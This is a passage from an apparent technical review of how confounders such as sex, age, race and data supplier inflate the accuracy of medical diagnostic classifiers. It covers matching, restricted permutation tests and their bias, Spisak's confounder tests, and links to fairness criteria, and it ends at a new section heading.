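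Among samples from the supplier that provided both patients and controls, the AUC was 0.936. At a threshold where 98% of controls tested negative, the test found 29 of that supplier's 59 cancers (49%) but 422 of the 432 from elsewhere (98%). One would expect this difference if the classifier had partly learned to recognise the supplier. Cancer type may also explain part of the difference, since 29 of the 40 missed cancers were in the bladder and the suppliers provided different mixes of cancers. A separate analysis of only that supplier's samples gave an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.892 for age and sex alone. The gap between 0.936 and 0.983 may reflect retraining on that supplier's samples, but the paper does not explain it.

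The groups also differed in race. About 94% of the patients were white, compared with 30% of the controls, so race alone would give an AUC of about 0.82. Matching pairs by age did not balance race or supplier. The AUC of 0.994 on people of the same age shows that the test had not learned age, but it could still have learned race, supplier or something else.

### Matching on everything in the records

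What can happen when researchers are able to match on much more is clear from an older study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays and then re-scored it on test sets of about 400 images, half of them showing a fracture. Only the way of choosing the images without a fracture changed:

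| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls as well | 0.67 |
| Matched on hospital variables too, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

A researcher who matched patients only on age and sex would have concluded that the network was sound. When patients were matched on all the variables, it did no better than chance (AUC confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Without any image, the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

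But some of the variables in the last two rows may be effects of the fracture. A broken hip causes pain, and a doctor who suspects one may mark the order as urgent. Matching on such variables can remove real signs of disease along with the shortcuts, much as matching on symptoms did in the COVID-19 study. The near-chance result therefore shows that the network could not tell a fracture from a healthy hip among patients the hospital had treated alike, where a doctor would most want help, but it doesn't prove that the network had learned nothing about bones.

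A well-trained network can detect hip fractures. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after they matched patients on every available variable. Fewer variables were available for that model, so this test was less strict than the first.

### A baseline that is not statistically significant

Some researchers use the baseline to decide whether to correct for a variable. Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, tried to predict which of 119 patients would be in remission after therapy. They first tried age alone and sex alone. Age did no better than chance, so they did not treat it as a confounder. Sex predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 59%, which is the average of the accuracy among patients who went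 into remission and the accuracy among those who did not. This result was not statistically significant, but they corrected for sex anyway.

The caution was justified. Men made up 57% of the patients who went into remission and 39% of the others, an imbalance of 0.18. With about 60 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.36. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no link between sex and remission in the wider population to a link strong enough for a classifier that detects only sex to predict remission with an AUC of 0.68.

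A significance test is also the wrong tool for this decision, because it assesses whether the link exists outside the study. A classifier can exploit an imbalance that arose by chance, since cross-validation trains and tests it on patients from the same imbalanced sample. Among these 119 patients, the imbalance was 0.18 regardless of the p-value, so a perfect sex detector would have had an AUC of 0.59.

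## Shuffling labels within each sex or age group

Matching by sex would leave only 80 of the 200 people in the invented phone study, whereas a permutation test keeps all of them. A researcher shuffles the diagnoses, trains the classifier again and sees what AUC it reaches with the wrong labels. Chaibub Neto adapted this to confounding by shuffling the diagnoses separately among men and among women. He used the result to test whether a classifier had learned anything beyond the confounder and to measure how much of its AUC came from the confounder. The test works well, but the measure turned out to be biased.

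### Two ways of shuffling

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the diagnoses across the whole sample. A restricted permutation test shuffles them only among people with the same value of the confounder. Chaibub Neto illustrates the difference with 16 people, six of them ill. If the confounder is sex, there are seven men, four of them ill, and nine women, two of them ill:

| | Men | Women | Ill men | Ill women |
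|---|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnoses | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Restricted shuffle | 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Another restricted shuffle | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary shuffle | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Another ordinary shuffle | 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every restricted shuffle has four ill men and two ill women, so sex predicts the shuffled diagnosis exactly as well as it predicts the true one. This rule allows 35 × 36 = 1,260 arrangements of the diagnoses, compared with 8,008 without it.

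The full procedure is:

1. Split the people into a training set and a test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the men in the training set, then among the women. Do the same in the test set.
3. Train the classifier from scratch on the features and the shuffled training diagnoses.
4. Score the people in the test set and compute the AUC against their shuffled diagnoses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

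The AUCs from all the repeats form the null distribution. The p-value is the share of them at least as high as the AUC with the true diagnoses. The ordinary test differs only in step 2.

### What each null distribution means

The ordinary null distribution, which centres on 0.5, shows what AUCs to expect if the features have no connection with the diagnosis, whether through the disease or through sex. A classifier that beats it may have learned only to detect sex. In the phone study, a perfect sex detector's AUC of 0.80 is more than seven standard deviations above 0.5.

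The restricted null distribution shows the AUCs to expect if the features are related to the diagnosis only through sex. The perfect sex detector gets 0.80 on every restricted shuffle, because 80 of the 100 people labeled as patients are always men. Its AUC of 0.80 on the true labels is therefore no higher than expected. To beat this null, a classifier needs information that distinguishes patients from controls of the same sex.

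The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the diagnoses of two men does not make the data any more or less probable. Chaibub Neto points out that the p-value is exact under this assumption alone. The features need not be normally distributed, and the method works with any classifier and any performance measure. Rao and colleagues had already used the same test on predictions from brain scans, also assuming exchangeability among people with the same value of the confounder.

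Exchangeability fails if people of the same sex differ in some other way that is related to both the diagnosis and the features. In the Bridge2AI voice data, all the controls were American, so a classifier that recognised Canadian recordings would easily beat a null distribution made by shuffling labels within each sex. A low p-value therefore shows that the classifier has learned something other than the confounder used to group people for shuffling, but that something may not be the disease.

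It also fails if the data contain several recordings of one person and the researcher shuffles the diagnoses recording by recording. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) list repeated measurements and relatives among the common cases where some shuffles would destroy a dependence in the real data. They recommend using only the shuffles that preserve it. For repeated recordings, this means shuffling the diagnoses by person, as in the mPower voice experiment.

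Shuffling changes nothing in a group whose members all have the same label. In the Bridge2AI data, every Canadian is a patient, so if a researcher also grouped people by country, the Canadians' labels would never change and the test would have to rely on the Americans.

### Three simulated cases

Chaibub Neto tried the restricted test on the simulated data with ten features that an earlier section described. In all three of these examples, sex affects the features:

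| | Correlation between sex and diagnosis | Does the disease affect the features? | AUC with true diagnoses | Centre of the restricted null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and sex | 0.8 | Yes | 0.98 | About 0.9 |
| Sex only | 0.6 | No | 0.75 | About 0.75 |
| No imbalance | 0 | Yes | Above 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first case, sex and disease together gave an AUC above the null, so the classifier had learned more than sex. In the second, the p-value was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the shuffled AUCs were at least as high as the real AUC of 0.75. In an ordinary test, that AUC would have been highly significant. In the third, sex was unrelated to the diagnosis, so shuffling labels within each sex had the same effect as shuffling them across everyone.

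He then ran four larger experiments with random forests, each on 1,000 simulated datasets of 200 to 600 people. When the disease had no effect on the features, the test produced false positives about as often as its significance level allows, even if sex was strongly linked to the diagnosis. The test usually detected an effect when there was one.

### The centre of the null as a measure of confounding

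In the first case, a natural interpretation is that sex contributes the 0.9 and the disease contributes the rest, up to 0.98. Chaibub Neto proposed this interpretation in general form, reasoning that restricted shuffling removes any direct link between features and diagnosis, so any remaining performance must come from the confounder.

He supported the proposal with a theorem about covariance. If Y* is a restricted shuffle of the diagnoses and E* is the average over all such shuffles, then

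**E\*[Cov(X, Y\*)] = Cov(X, C) · Cov(Y, C) / Var(C)**

The formula can be proved directly when the confounder C has two values, such as sex. Let p be the share of men, d_X the difference in the average feature between men and women, and d_Y the difference in the share who are ill. Within each sex, the features and the shuffled diagnoses are unrelated on average, so their covariance comes only from the differences between the sexes and equals p(1 − p)·d_X·d_Y. The right-hand side, Cov(X, C)·Cov(Y, C)/Var(C), gives the same result because Cov(X, C) = p(1 − p)·d_X, Cov(Y, C) = p(1 − p)·d_Y and Var(C) = p(1 − p). With more than two groups, the formula also requires either the average feature or the share of ill people to change linearly with C.

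Subtracting this average from Cov(X, Y) gives the partial covariance, a standard measure of the linear association that remains after C is accounted for. Chaibub Neto interpreted the partial covariance as the association due to the disease and the average as the association due only to the confounder. He proved a similar result for distance covariance, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

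He built two tools on this reading. The first is a test for confounding, which compares the centre of the restricted null, a*, with 0.5:

p = 1 − Φ((a* − 0.5)/(σ/√n))

Here n is the number of people in the test set and σ is the standard deviation of a useless classifier's AUC, the square root of the variance given in the first section. Using the number of shuffles in place of n would let a researcher make any tiny shift significant by shuffling more.

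The second tool is a corrected AUC, meant to estimate what the classifier's AUC would have been if the diagnosis and the confounder were unrelated. It is the value that would have the same p-value under the ordinary null as the real AUC has under the restricted one. For large test sets, both distributions are close to bell-shaped, and

AUC_corrected = 0.5 + (AUC − a*) · σ/s*

where s* is the standard deviation of the restricted null.

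Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied both tools to mPower walking data, with a test set of 331 patients and 1,255 controls. They divided people into six groups by sex and three age bands. Logistic regression and a random forest each had an AUC just above 0.81, and their restricted null distributions centred on about 0.7. The test for confounding gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, and the corrected AUCs were about 0.66.

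Both papers print the AUC version of the correction formula without the square root in σ. With the mPower numbers, the printed formula would give a corrected AUC barely above 0.50, so the reported 0.66 must come from the formula with the square root.

The correction can also allow for a real difference in risk. For the disease that is twice as common in men, Chaibub Neto subsamples the study so that sex and diagnosis are related as they are in the target population, then applies restricted shuffles to the subsample. The resulting null distribution is centred above 0.5. It replaces the ordinary null in both the test and the correction, so the corrected performance still includes the part due to sex that would also be present in the target population.

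### The objection from Ferrari and colleagues

The remaining performance does not always come from the confounder. Ferrari and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which the disease affected one of two features and C affected neither. Since C could not mislead any classifier, the centre of the restricted null should have stayed at 0.5 whatever the imbalance, but it rose steadily as the imbalance grew. Once C and the diagnosis were correlated enough, the test for confounding gave false positives.

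The phone study shows why. Suppose its features reveal the disease but not sex. Of the 100 men, 80 are ill. Shuffling the men's diagnoses still leaves 80 of them labelled ill, but on average only 64 of those 80 are real patients. Of the 20 women labelled ill, on average 4 are. So on average 68 of the 100 people labelled ill are real patients, compared with 32 of the 100 labelled healthy. The shuffled labels still correlate with the true diagnoses, so a classifier trained on them learns to detect the disease, just as a classifier trained on confounded diagnoses learned to detect sex.

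The formula from the earlier section applies with the roles reversed. The imbalance in real disease between shuffled "patients" and "controls" is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is the square of the sex imbalance, 0.6. If A is now the classifier's AUC for the disease, then

centre of the restricted null = ½ + 0.36 × (A − ½)

For a classifier with an AUC of 0.92, the null centres on 0.65. In a test set of 200 people, that is more than 50 standard errors above 0.5, so the test would almost certainly report confounding where there is none. The correction would then wrongly lower the AUC. If the classifiers trained on shuffled labels rank people in roughly the same way as the original, s* is about 0.03 and the corrected AUC is about 0.87.

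Ferrari and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 95% of the patients share one value of C. If the controls are equally skewed in the other direction, about 90% of the people labeled as patients after shuffling are real patients.

They also repeated the experiment with 100 features, at imbalances of 0.7 and 0.9. When C had no effect on the features, the measure still increased with the strength of the disease's effect, most visibly at 0.9. When C did have an effect, the measure was higher for diseases that were easier to detect. It should have been lower, since a classifier gains less from a confounder when the disease is easy to detect.

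They also object that the measure depends on the imbalance in the particular dataset, which makes it hard to rank confounders by how dangerous they are. This is a drawback when planning a study, and their proposed alternative, the Confounding Index, avoids it. But a researcher who wants to know how much sex has inflated an existing result needs a measure that depends on the dataset, because the amount of inflation also depends on the dataset.

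### The reply

Chaibub Neto and several co-authors accepted in 2019 that the restricted null gives a biased estimate of the confounder's contribution, and worked out the bias for the linear model from the section on causal structures, where θ_XY and θ_XC are the effects of the disease and the confounder on the feature and R_YC is the correlation between diagnosis and confounder. The feature is correlated with the confounder for two reasons, the direct effect and the fact that people with C = 1 are more often ill:

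Cov(X, C) = θ_XC + θ_XY · R_YC

Putting this into the theorem gives the centre of the restricted null:

**E\*[Cov(X, Y\*)] = θ_XC · R_YC + θ_XY · R_YC²**

The first term is the confounder's contribution, which the measure was supposed to capture. The second is part of the disease's effect. So the theorem is correct, and the mistake was to attribute its whole right-hand side to the confounder.

If θ_XC = 0, θ_XY = 0.5 and R_YC = 0.6, the confounder doesn't affect the feature, so it contributes nothing to the total covariance of 0.5. But the null centres on 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, so the method would wrongly attribute 36% of the covariance to the confounder. In the earlier example with θ_XY = 0.2 and θ_XC = 0.3, the confounder contributes 0.18 of a total of 0.38, but the null centres on 0.252.

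The two terms are correct only if the disease has no effect on the features or the confounder is unrelated to the diagnosis. Simulations in the 2019 paper showed the same pattern. The centre of the null distribution matched the confounder's contribution when θ_XY was zero, but not in the other two examples, one of which had no confounder effect.

### Why the 2018 simulations missed the problem

Chaibub Neto had tested his method in 2018 on data with a disease signal and no confounding, and found well-controlled error rates. According to his table of simulation settings, he set θ, the effect of the confounder on the features, to zero in that experiment, but he also set p₁₀ equal to p₁₁ and p₀₁ equal to p₀₀. Half of the patients and half of the controls then have C = 1, so the confounder is unrelated to the diagnosis. With R_YC = 0, both terms of the formula vanish and the null centres on 0.5,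 which explains the well-controlled error rates. The experiment with neither a disease signal nor confounding used the same settings, and the third of his illustrated cases also removed the imbalance. None of the three combined an imbalance with a confounder that does not affect the features, which is the case that Ferrari and colleagues tried.

The bias was already present in his first illustrated case, but nobody could have detected it there. If neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5, his model predicts a null centre of 0.88, which agrees with the reported value of about 0.9. The centre would be 0.84 without any effect of the disease, and still 0.77 without any effect of sex.

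### Why the test for disease signal survives

The same algebra shows that the first test is sound. Subtracting the centre of the null from the total covariance gives

(θ_XY + θ_XC · R_YC) − (θ_XC · R_YC + θ_XY · R_YC²) = θ_XY · (1 − R_YC²)

The confounder's effect cancels completely, and what remains is zero if the disease has no effect on the feature and otherwise has the same sign as that effect. If exchangeability holds, a researcher can therefore trust that a classifier that beats the restricted null has learned something beyond the confounder.

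But the gap is smaller than the disease's effect, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of that effect. At a correlation of 0.6 the gap is 64% of the effect, and at 0.9 only 19%. The test is therefore weaker in very unbalanced studies, where a non-significant result is little evidence that the disease has no effect. For the mPower classifiers, the gap between 0.81 and 0.7 is good evidence that they learned more than sex and age band. Neither the 0.7 nor the corrected 0.66 is a reliable estimate of anything clinically useful. Age affects how people walk, so some of the 0.2 between chance and 0.7 is probably confounding, but the method can't measure how much.

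Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, objects more broadly that the 2018 method fails to control false positives, a known problem with "balanced permutations". In these shuffles, each new group must contain equal parts of the old ones, and the problem is that two such shuffles in a row may not make another valid one. Shuffling within each sex avoids this problem, since any sequence of such shuffles is also a shuffle within each sex. His objection is right about the test for confounding, for the reason Ferrari and colleagues gave, but it does not apply to the test for disease signal.

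Some researchers still use restricted permutations to measure confounding. Sinha and Raamana (2025) use them in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* to estimate how much bias remains after different corrections, and report that correcting for a true confounder can increase the bias. If the disease affects the features in their simulations, some of what they count as bias could be disease signal.

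### What coarse age bands do

Sex has two values, but a researcher who shuffles labels within age groups has to choose how wide to make the groups. People in a wide group still differ in age, and the older ones may be more likely to be ill. Shuffling within the group removes this link between age and illness, so the null distribution doesn't include all the performance a classifier can get from age.

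Consider 100 patients and 100 controls in four age groups, and a classifier that recognises the age group perfectly and knows nothing else:

| | Youngest | Second | Third | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Controls | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| "Patients" after shuffling within two wide bands (average) | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |

The classifier's AUC is 0.75. Shuffling labels within the four age groups gives a null distribution centred on 0.75, so the test correctly detects no signal beyond age. If the researcher merges the two younger groups and the two older groups, the null centres on 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The classifier's AUC is then three standard deviations above the null mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.001 and a false disease signal. Wide age bands therefore make the confounding look smaller than it is and invalidate an otherwise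 valid test.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried different numbers of age bands in the mPower data. The restricted null had much lower AUCs with two bands, divided at age 59, than with three. Four bands raised the AUCs slightly more, and five made no further difference. The researchers still used three bands for their main results, reasoning that three captured enough of the age signal, so their restricted null of about 0.7 is probably a little too low to compare with the observed 0.81. They discuss only the risk of underestimating confounding, but false evidence of a disease signal is arguably worse.

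Narrower bands solve this problem but leave fewer people in each, and so fewer ways to shuffle the labels. Shuffling has no effect in bands that contain only patients or only controls. Adding sex doubles the number of groups. A sensible check is to narrow the bands until the centre of the null distribution stops rising, as it did at four bands in the mPower data.

Spisak's "full confounder test" avoids bands by using exact ages. Its null hypothesis is the same, that the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the diagnosis among people with the same value of the confounder. It is also faster, because it keeps the original classifier's predictions instead of training a new classifier for every shuffle. The test uses a statistical model of how the diagnosis depends on age, so that shuffles giving the diagnosis to people of a likely age come up more often. *Can we predict sleep health based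 on brain features?*, a study using the UK Biobank, a large British health database, applied this test with 1,000 shuffles to check whether its predictions came entirely from a confounder. The result depends on the model of age and diagnosis being right. If the model assumes that risk rises steadily with age but the disease is most common in middle age, the shuffles again leave out some of the link with age, and a classifier that has learned only age can pass the test.

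## Testing whether the scores depend on the confounder

Spisak's test needs only three facts about each person in the test set: the score, the diagnosis and the confounder. A hospital could therefore run a test like this on a commercial product without seeing inside it, using its own patients. Tests of this kind examine one of two things:

- **Do scores differ with the confounder among people with the same diagnosis?** If they don't, R is independent of C given Y, written R ⟂ C | Y.
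- **Do scores differ with the diagnosis among people with the same value of the confounder?** If they don't, R is independent of Y given C, written R ⟂ Y | C.

Two imaginary classifiers for the phone study give opposite answers. One detects sex perfectly and flags every man and no woman, while the other detects the disease perfectly:

| Share flagged | 80 ill men | 20 healthy men | 20 ill women | 80 healthy women |
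|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex detector | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Disease detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The sex detector flags every man and no woman, whether or not they are ill. Its scores therefore depend on sex given the diagnosis, but are independent of the diagnosis given sex. The disease detector's scores are independent of sex given the diagnosis (R ⟂ C | Y holds), but depend on the diagnosis given sex (R ⟂ Y | C fails).

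Simply comparing men's scores with women's would not distinguish the two classifiers well. The disease detector flags 80 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women because that is how many are ill, so its output has a correlation of 0.6 with sex even though it does not use sex. Spisak therefore compares people with the same diagnosis.

### The pattern to expect from each kind of classifier

Chaibub Neto and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out which links should appear in the test data for four kinds of classifier:

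| What the classifier learned from | R and Y | R and C | C and Y | R and Y, given C | R and C, given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and confounder | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked |
| Confounder only | Linked | Linked | Linked | **Independent** | Linked |
| Features with the effect of C removed | Linked | Linked | Linked | Linked | **Independent** |
| Matched people, also used for testing | Linked | Linked | **Independent** | Linked | Linked |

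The first three classifiers have the same simple correlations, and only the last two columns tell them apart.

The bottom row shows that scores can depend on sex without inflating the AUC. Matching doesn't change how men and women walk, so a classifier trained on matched people may still give men higher scores. Without a sex imbalance, this lowers the AUC, as in the earlier simulation.

The table is valid only if effects never cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. Suppose the disease raises a feature by 0.3, the confounder lowers it by 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.6. By the earlier formula, the covariance between feature and diagnosis is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so the feature looks useless even though the disease changes it. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small study near-cancellation would look the same.

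Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran the tests on 3,944 mPower participants, with age as the confounder. They trained random forests on 50 features from the contest's winning neural network and repeated the analysis on 30 random splits. All five links were statistically significant, as expected from a classifier that has learned both age and disease. The tests also showed that two corrections had failed to remove the effect of age.

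### Rank correlation and distance correlation

To measure these links, they started with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value by its place in the order (the youngest person gets 1, the next 2) and then computes an ordinary correlation. A partial correlation subtracts the part that runs through a third variable:

r(R, C | Y) = (r_RC − r_RY · r_CY) / √((1 − r_RY²)(1 − r_CY²))

For example, suppose a classifier's scores correlate 0.5 with the diagnosis and 0.7 with the confounder, and the diagnosis and confounder correlate 0.6 with each other. The partial correlation between score and confounder, given the diagnosis, is then 0.58, while the partial correlation between score and diagnosis, given the confounder, is only 0.14, so the classifier has mostly learned the confounder.

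Rank correlation can miss a relationship that changes direction, such as scores that are high for the youngest and oldest people and low in between. Partial rank correlation also pools patients and controls. If scores rise with age among patients and fall with age among controls, the two trends can cancel, so examining each group separately is safer.

Partial rank correlation can also show direct links that don't exist. The subtraction is correct only if the links with the third variable are straight lines. If a link is curved, part of it remains and looks like a direct link. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, even slight departures from straight lines or bell-shaped distributions produced too many false positives. Age can cause this problem as the third variable, but a yes-or-no diagnosis can't, because two points always lie on a straight line.

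Distance correlation also detects curved links. It checks, across every pair of people, whether those with very different ages also tend to have very different scores. It is zero only if the two variables are independent. However, a partial distance correlation of zero doesn't guarantee conditional independence, and the method is slow, since 3,944 people form 7.8 million pairs. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore used it only to double-check cases where the rank correlation had found no link.

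A simpler option for sex comes from *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). If two variables are independent, any classifier that predicts one from the other has an AUC of 0.5. A researcher can therefore compute how well the disease score separates men from women among patients and among controls. An AUC far from 0.5 is evidence that the scores depend on sex. For the simulated classifier that had learned only sex, both AUCs would be 0.92. An AUC of 0.5 is weaker evidence that the scores don't depend on sex, because it could also arise if men's scores were more spread out than women's in both directions.

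### Why age is harder to hold fixed than sex

If the variable to hold fixed has only a few values, researchers can split people by value and run an ordinary test within each group. The diagnosis has two values, so testing R ⟂ C | Y is easy even when C is age. They shuffle the ages among the patients and separately among the controls, then count how often the shuffled ages fit the scores at least as well as the real ones do.

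Testing R ⟂ Y | C is easy when C is sex but much harder when C is exact age, because few people in a study are exactly the same age. The test then has to assume that people of nearly the same age are alike. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that some such assumption is needed. Without one, a test that keeps its false-positive rate under a set limit for every continuous distribution can't detect a real link more often than that limit.

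*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look strongly linked even among people with nearly the same value of the third variable, although the link comes entirely from that variable.

Real data rarely behave like that, and He and colleagues trace most practical failures to estimation errors. Many tests first estimate how each variable's average changes with the one held fixed, and errors in these curves look like a link between the two variables. In two of their simulated problems, the false-positive rates were 21% and 10%, above the usual 5%. Testing more people makes this worse if the curves don't improve, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the errors. Large studies that adjust for age with a crude curve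 are therefore at particular risk.

### The partial and full confounder tests

Spisak's two tests have opposite null hypotheses, so a small p-value is bad news in one and good news in the other:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | R ⟂ C \| Y | The scores depend on the confounder beyond its link with the diagnosis |
| Full confounder test | R ⟂ Y \| C | The scores contain something beyond the confounder |

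The previous section described the full test, which shuffles the diagnoses. The partial test shuffles the confounder instead, in a way that preserves its link with the label:

1. Fit a curve for how the confounder varies with the label, assuming bell-shaped scatter around it.
2. Pair people at random. For each pair, compute how probable their confounder values would be if they exchanged them, relative to how probable they are now. Swap them or leave them, at random, with those odds.
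3. Repeat with new pairs, 50 times in all, to get one shuffled copy of the confounder.
4. Make 1,000 copies. The p-value is the share of them that predict the scores at least as well as the real confounder does, measured by R², the share of variance explained.

If patients average 61 years old and controls 35, as in mPower, and the standard deviation is 12 in both groups, the odds of swapping the ages of a 65-year-old patient and a 30-year-old control are about 1 to 550. A 50-year-old patient and a 45-year-old control would swap ages 29% of the time, and two patients would swap half the time.

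Spisak needed this method because his tests also cover continuous outcomes, such as intelligence. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, shuffling ages separately among patients and among controls tests the same null hypothesis and does not require ages to be normally distributed.

Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, the first version of the paper, gives the partial test's results on simulated data. Each cell below shows the range of detection rates over 16 settings, with 100 simulated datasets per setting:

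| Share of score variance due to the confounder | 50 people | 100 people | 500 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0–7% | 1–10% | 0–7% | 0–7% |
| About 4% | 7–44% | 17–54% | 84–100% | 94–100% |
| About 12% | 38–84% | 75–98% | 100% | 100% |
| About 25% | 82–99% | 96–100% | 100% | 100% |

The false-positive rate stayed under control for moderately skewed distributions and curved links, and rose too high only for an extremely skewed distribution. Each setting had only 100 datasets, so an observed rate of up to 11% is compatible with the intended 5%.

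### What the tests found in brain scans

Spisak applied the partial test to 999 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project. A model predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from the connections between brain regions, with an R² of 0.095. The confounders were age group and the project phase of the scan. The predictions depended significantly on both (p < 0.0001) and were higher for younger people and later scans.

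The predictions were more strongly linked to scan date than intelligence alone would explain. If intelligence were the only link and all relationships were linear, the R² between predictions and date would be the product of the other two R² values, 0.095 × 0.032 = 0.003. The observed R² was 0.071. Spisak suggests that the kind of people who volunteered may have changed as the project became better known.

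The second dataset, ABIDE, combines brain scans from many centres. A classifier trained on 402 people with autism and 464 without had an AUC of 0.71. Its scores depended on the centre and on how much people moved their heads in the scanner (both p < 0.0001), and people who moved more got higher scores for autism. COMBAT, a standard method for removing differences between centres, raised the AUC to 0.75, but the scores still depended on the centre (p = 0.009).

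The full test was useful in one case. In the 2021 version, Spisak tried to remove the effect of head motion by regressing it out of the features. The AUC dropped to 0.59, and the link between scores and motion became stronger and changed direction. The full test gave p = 0.1, so there was no good evidence that the scores still reflected anything beyond motion. In the 2022 version, the same kind of correction left an AUC of 0.69 and no detectable link with motion, so the reversal may have depended on how he did the correction.

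*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used both tests on models that predicted seven sleep habits from brain scans of 28,088 people. According to the partial test, the best models relied partly on age and sex for every habit except being a morning or evening person. According to the full test, none relied on them entirely (p ≤ 0.001). But models given only age and sex did about as well for most habits, and the brain models were barely better than chance. With thousands of people, the full test can detect a contribution beyond age and sex that is too small to matter, so a comparison with a demographic-only baseline is still needed.

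The full test also requires scores for people the model was not trained on, because a model that had memorised their labels would seem to predict them better than the confounder alone could. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* ran both tests with head size as the confounder, on a model "trained and tested on the entire sample". If that means the same people were used for both, a small p-value from the full test would be little evidence that the scores depend on more than head size.

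### When the tests mislead

A classifier that measured only the severity of Parkinson's would still fail the partial test if older patients had more advanced disease, because it would give them higher scores. Controls provide a useful comparison because people without the disease can't differ in its severity. If scores rise with age among patients but not among controls, severity is a plausible explanation. If they rise in both groups, the classifier may be using a shortcut, but the same pattern would appear if the effects of ageing resembled those of the disease. Undiagnosed disease among older controls could also produce it, especially in studies that rely on people to report their own diagnosis.

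A non-significant result doesn't prove independence either. In a study of 100 people, the partial test would miss a confounder that accounts for 4% of the variation in scores about half the time or more. If the phone study's classifier used sex to that extent and no other information, its AUC would be 0.57. The test would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size in the Human Connectome data, so the non-significant result there after the corrections is fairly reassuring. Confidence intervals for the score's AUC for sex, calculated separately in patients and controls, would be more informative than the p-value alone.

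Errors in recording the confounder affect the two tests differently. Suppose the phone study recorded the wrong sex for 10% of its participants, and the classifier detects true sex perfectly:

| Share flagged | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as men | 72 of 74 (97%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Recorded as women | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

Among patients, the gap between men and women shrinks from 100 percentage points to 66, so the partial test becomes less sensitive. The full test's error is more dangerous, because it makes the classifier seem to detect the disease when it detects only sex. Among people recorded as men, the classifier flags 97% of patients but 69% of controls, because the women recorded as men are mostly controls and the classifier correctly identifies them as women.

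*Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (Sajadi, 2026) shows that the data alone can't settle whether a variable measured with noise explains the link between two others. In one example, two variables have a covariance of 0.18 with each other, and each has a covariance of 0.3 with a noisy measurement of a third. If noise makes up half the variance of that measurement, the third variable explains the whole link. If noise makes up a quarter, a covariance of 0.06 remains, yet the observed data are identical in both cases. Sajadi's solution is to limit the possible noise using outside information, such as repeated measurements, and to count a link as real only if it is larger than that much noise could produce. The problem matters less for age and sex, which studies usually record well, than for symptoms or smoking.

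### The same condition as a fairness rule

Fairness researchers call R ⟂ C | Y equalised odds, a rule that Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It is the milder alternative to hiding a patient's group that an earlier section described. For a yes-or-no classifier, it requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in men and women. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) also states it for continuous variables, which include age.

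Methods for auditing fairness can therefore help detect confounding, as long as they compare people with the same diagnosis. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses distance covariance to test predictions against several variables at once, which could reveal that a classifier scores older women differently even if neither age nor sex alone shows an effect. But the test pools patients and controls, so it would flag even a perfect disease detector in the phone study. To look for confounding, a researcher would have to run it separately in each group.

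*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) tests equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns patients. This half is less useful for confounding, because severity can make the result misleading among patients but not among controls. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) tests both halves by shuffling and notes that smaller gaps become statistically significant as samples grow.

All these tests require diagnoses, which a clinic may not have until long after it starts using a classifier. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) proposes tests that use only unlabelled data. Only one of the two versions requires knowing the share of ill people in each sample.

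## Retraining with stronger, weaker and reversed imbalance

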